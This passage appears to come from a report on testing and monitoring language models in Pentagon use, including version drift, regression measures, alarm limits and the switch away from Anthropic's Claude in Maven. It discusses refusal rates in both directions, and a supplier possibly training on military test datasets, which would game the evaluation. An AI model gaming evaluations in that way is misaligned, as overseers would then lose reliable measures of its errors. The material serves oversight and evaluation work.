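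Almost all of the fall in instruction-following came from formatting. When the scoring allowed small differences in layout, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.04 points worse than GPT-5.5. An officer reading a summary might not notice such differences, but software that reads a grid reference from the first line would fail if the reference appeared elsewhere.

Testers need repeated runs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. For a question that a model gets right about half the time, the standard error of the difference between two versions is:

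√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

With 10 runs per version this is 22 percentage points, so a 20-point fall could easily be chance. With 50 runs it is 10 points. Xu and Wu also checked what a tester would see from one run per version. Across all their comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those belonged to questions that had reliably got worse. In another 115 cases, a question had reliably got worse but the single runs didn't show a right answer turning wrong.

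A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The supplier can assign that name to an updated model, so this may have been an ordinary version change that users couldn't see.

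Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes tests of a Claude model whose supplier, Anthropic, says it does not update the weights or configuration behind a given model name. The model used extended reasoning on 59% of runs in June and on 100% later. The researchers conclude that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because the software that serves the model can also change, and they advise recording the date of every test.

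*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. An effect that averaged 1.18 on the study's scale in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. A fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros, although the researchers checked the protocol and the model's address.

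Smaller changes may matter more in daily use. In a limited manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one Claude version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. A database function that passed every test one day failed a safety check the next, even though the version had not changed.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared signals that might predict which answers will get worse after an update, such as low confidence and a large shift between the old and new versions in the probabilities they give to each word. The best signal depended on the task, and none was best for every update. Sheng and Lu also showed that software could send risky requests back to the old version. But the signals require access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models do not give, and the fallback works only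 while the old version is still available.

### What the user can check

The basic tool is a fixed set of tasks that testers rerun for every new version, and at intervals between versions. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for it:

*D* = share of requests for which the type of outcome changes

The outcome might be an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human. Suppose a navy reruns 400 requests and the outcome changes for 48, so *D* is 12%. If running the old version twice gives different outcomes for 20 requests, chance accounts for about 5 of those 12 points. Staff should inspect all 48, since some changes may be improvements. *D* does not count a change from "the channel is clear" to "the channel is mined", because both are answers, so testers must score the content as well. *RADE* also recommends adding new requests that differ from the fixed ones.

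Testers can check some parts of a language model's output against a known answer, even when the output as a whole doesn't have one. For example, they can add an invented mine report to a set of old logs and check that every summary mentions it and gives the right position. For a draft plan, software can check that the route avoids unsurveyed water and that the drone's battery will last.

Experts have to judge the rest. They can use a checklist that covers omissions, unsupported statements and missing warnings, and compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Reviewing 100 summaries at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, and a sample of that size can still miss a rare but serious error.

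Staff corrections take less work to collect but are easy to misread. Suppose staff correct 6% of the old model's summaries, and in trials they notice 60% of planted errors. The true error rate is then about 6% / 0.6 = 10%. If they correct only 4% of the new model's summaries, but notice only 30% of its mistakes because these are unfamiliar, the true rate has risen to about 13%. Asking users for feedback introduces a different bias. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes a practitioner who said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

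Models can also invent facts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a test in which leading models invented facts on 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, especially when given source documents. If the model has to cite its sources, software can confirm that each document exists, contains the quoted words and is the latest version. A person, or a second model that people check, still has to decide whether the passage supports the statement. Citations don't reveal omissions, such as a mine report that the summary left out.

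Monitoring should also count refusals. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he feared that a guardrail or refusal could interrupt a military operation (Fortune, 2026). A sudden fall in refusals deserves as much attention as a rise, because the model may have stopped declining requests that it should decline.

### The Pentagon's change of supplier

Maven, the programme whose image recognition failed in Ukrainian snow, later added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which ran inside the Maven Smart System that Palantir builds. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described its role more modestly, as a chatbot on top of existing software with no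 connection to weapons. Both descriptions can be true, because a list of targets can influence a strike even if the model that wrote it doesn't control anything.

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the court's decision on 25 September.

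A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model was simple. The software around it was harder to change. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used several prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that even starting the transition would take more than a month.

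Meanwhile, 25 heavy users of AI in five regional commands compared possible replacements. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that adjusting the prompts for each model improved the results. Adjusting prompts is a fair way to find out what each model can do, but it doesn't show how a model would perform with the prompts already in Maven. The trials also ran on a separate platform.

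Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. These remarks cover preference and speed but not accuracy, and people can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

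Michael also called relying on one model a mistake. Using several suppliers gives a better fallback, provided that staff have tested each model with the instructions and documents it would use. Older software may no longer be available as another fallback. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems.

More suppliers also mean more versions to test. Salcedo (2026) reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* that new Gemini models arrived in April on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. Grok and ChatGPT followed in August. The number of suppliers cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May. If each of the eight released four versions a year, testers would have 32 versions to review, which would take 800 hours at 25 hours of expert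 review per version. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match, while its January strategy requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of release.

### Old test results and alarm limits

The test tasks, scoring checklists and records of how well people do the same work remain useful after a change of supplier. The old model's scores set a standard for the new model but don't show that it meets that standard. Engineers have to retest the instructions, because wording that worked around one model's habits may confuse another. Staff also have to relearn which mistakes to look for. Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about people trusting the new system too much at first, and the article warns that they will check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones.

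Alarm limits need recalculating too. Suppose staff normally correct 5% of 200 summaries a week, and engineers set the limit three standard errors higher:

5% + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 9.6%

If the normal rate for the new model is 9%, this limit will raise an alarm in about a third of weeks even when nothing has changed. If the normal rate is 2%, corrections would have to rise nearly fivefold before anyone got a warning. The navy should decide whether the new model's error rate is acceptable before setting a limit around it. Otherwise engineers could silence the alarms by accepting a worse model as normal.

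### What is public about monitoring

Contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit provide the most detail. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI let the Pentagon give the companies test datasets for military uses. A February 2026 amendment allows OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff and has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely.

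The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract task for testing and refining OpenAI's national-security models. One document defined these models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that document was a draft and that the final contract doesn't contain the phrase. In the later version, the text of the testing task is blacked out.

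The Pentagon may have a detailed monitoring plan, but outsiders can't judge it. The official who described the trials with 25 users declined to share any measurements. None of these accounts gives an error, correction or refusal rate for a language model in Maven, or the result that would make the Pentagon withdraw one. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had announced its agreements with eight AI companies while giving "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

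### Who can close the loop

| | Can see | Usually cannot see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training, planned versions, safety filters | Classified requests and their consequences | The model and its filters |
| Integrator, such as Palantir | Instructions, documents sent to the model, software errors | Training data, what happened after an answer | Instructions, document search, choice of model for each task |
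| Military user | Requests, corrections, what happened later | Training data, unannounced changes | Permitted uses, human checks, choice of supplier |

How much the supplier can see depends on where the model runs. Anthropic said in a court filing that it had no visibility into Claude and no way to shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon could test models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) cites an Anthropic executive's statement that updates needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider. The approval requirement protects the user from unexpected updates, but without visibility into the model, the supplier learns about failures only if somebody reports them.

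OpenAI has a different arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety software, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI should therefore notice more problems itself. However, an update to the safety software could change which requests are refused, even if the model stays the same. The published contract extract requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be tested before deployment, but doesn't mention retesting after an update.

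A contract could connect the three parties with terms such as these:

- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its safety filters or the software that serves it, even if the name stays the same.
- The old version remains available until the new one has passed the user's tests, and for a set period afterwards.
- The integrator records the model version, date, instructions and documents behind each answer, and the military user owns those records.
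- The user may run its own tests at any time and keep some of them secret from the supplier.
- The integrator turns serious failures into examples without classified details, and the supplier must respond to them by a deadline.
- A named officer can suspend the model without asking either company.

Notice before release would also help with the Pentagon's 30-day rule, because testers could start a month earlier. Emergency security fixes would need an exception, with testing immediately afterwards.

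The secret tests matter because the 2025 agreements allow suppliers to receive military test datasets, and a company could train on them, even by accident. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Suppliers still have to take part, because only they can correct a fault inside the model. Removing classified details from the record of a failure may also remove whatever caused the failure, and engineers with security clearances would then have to reproduce it on the military's own network.
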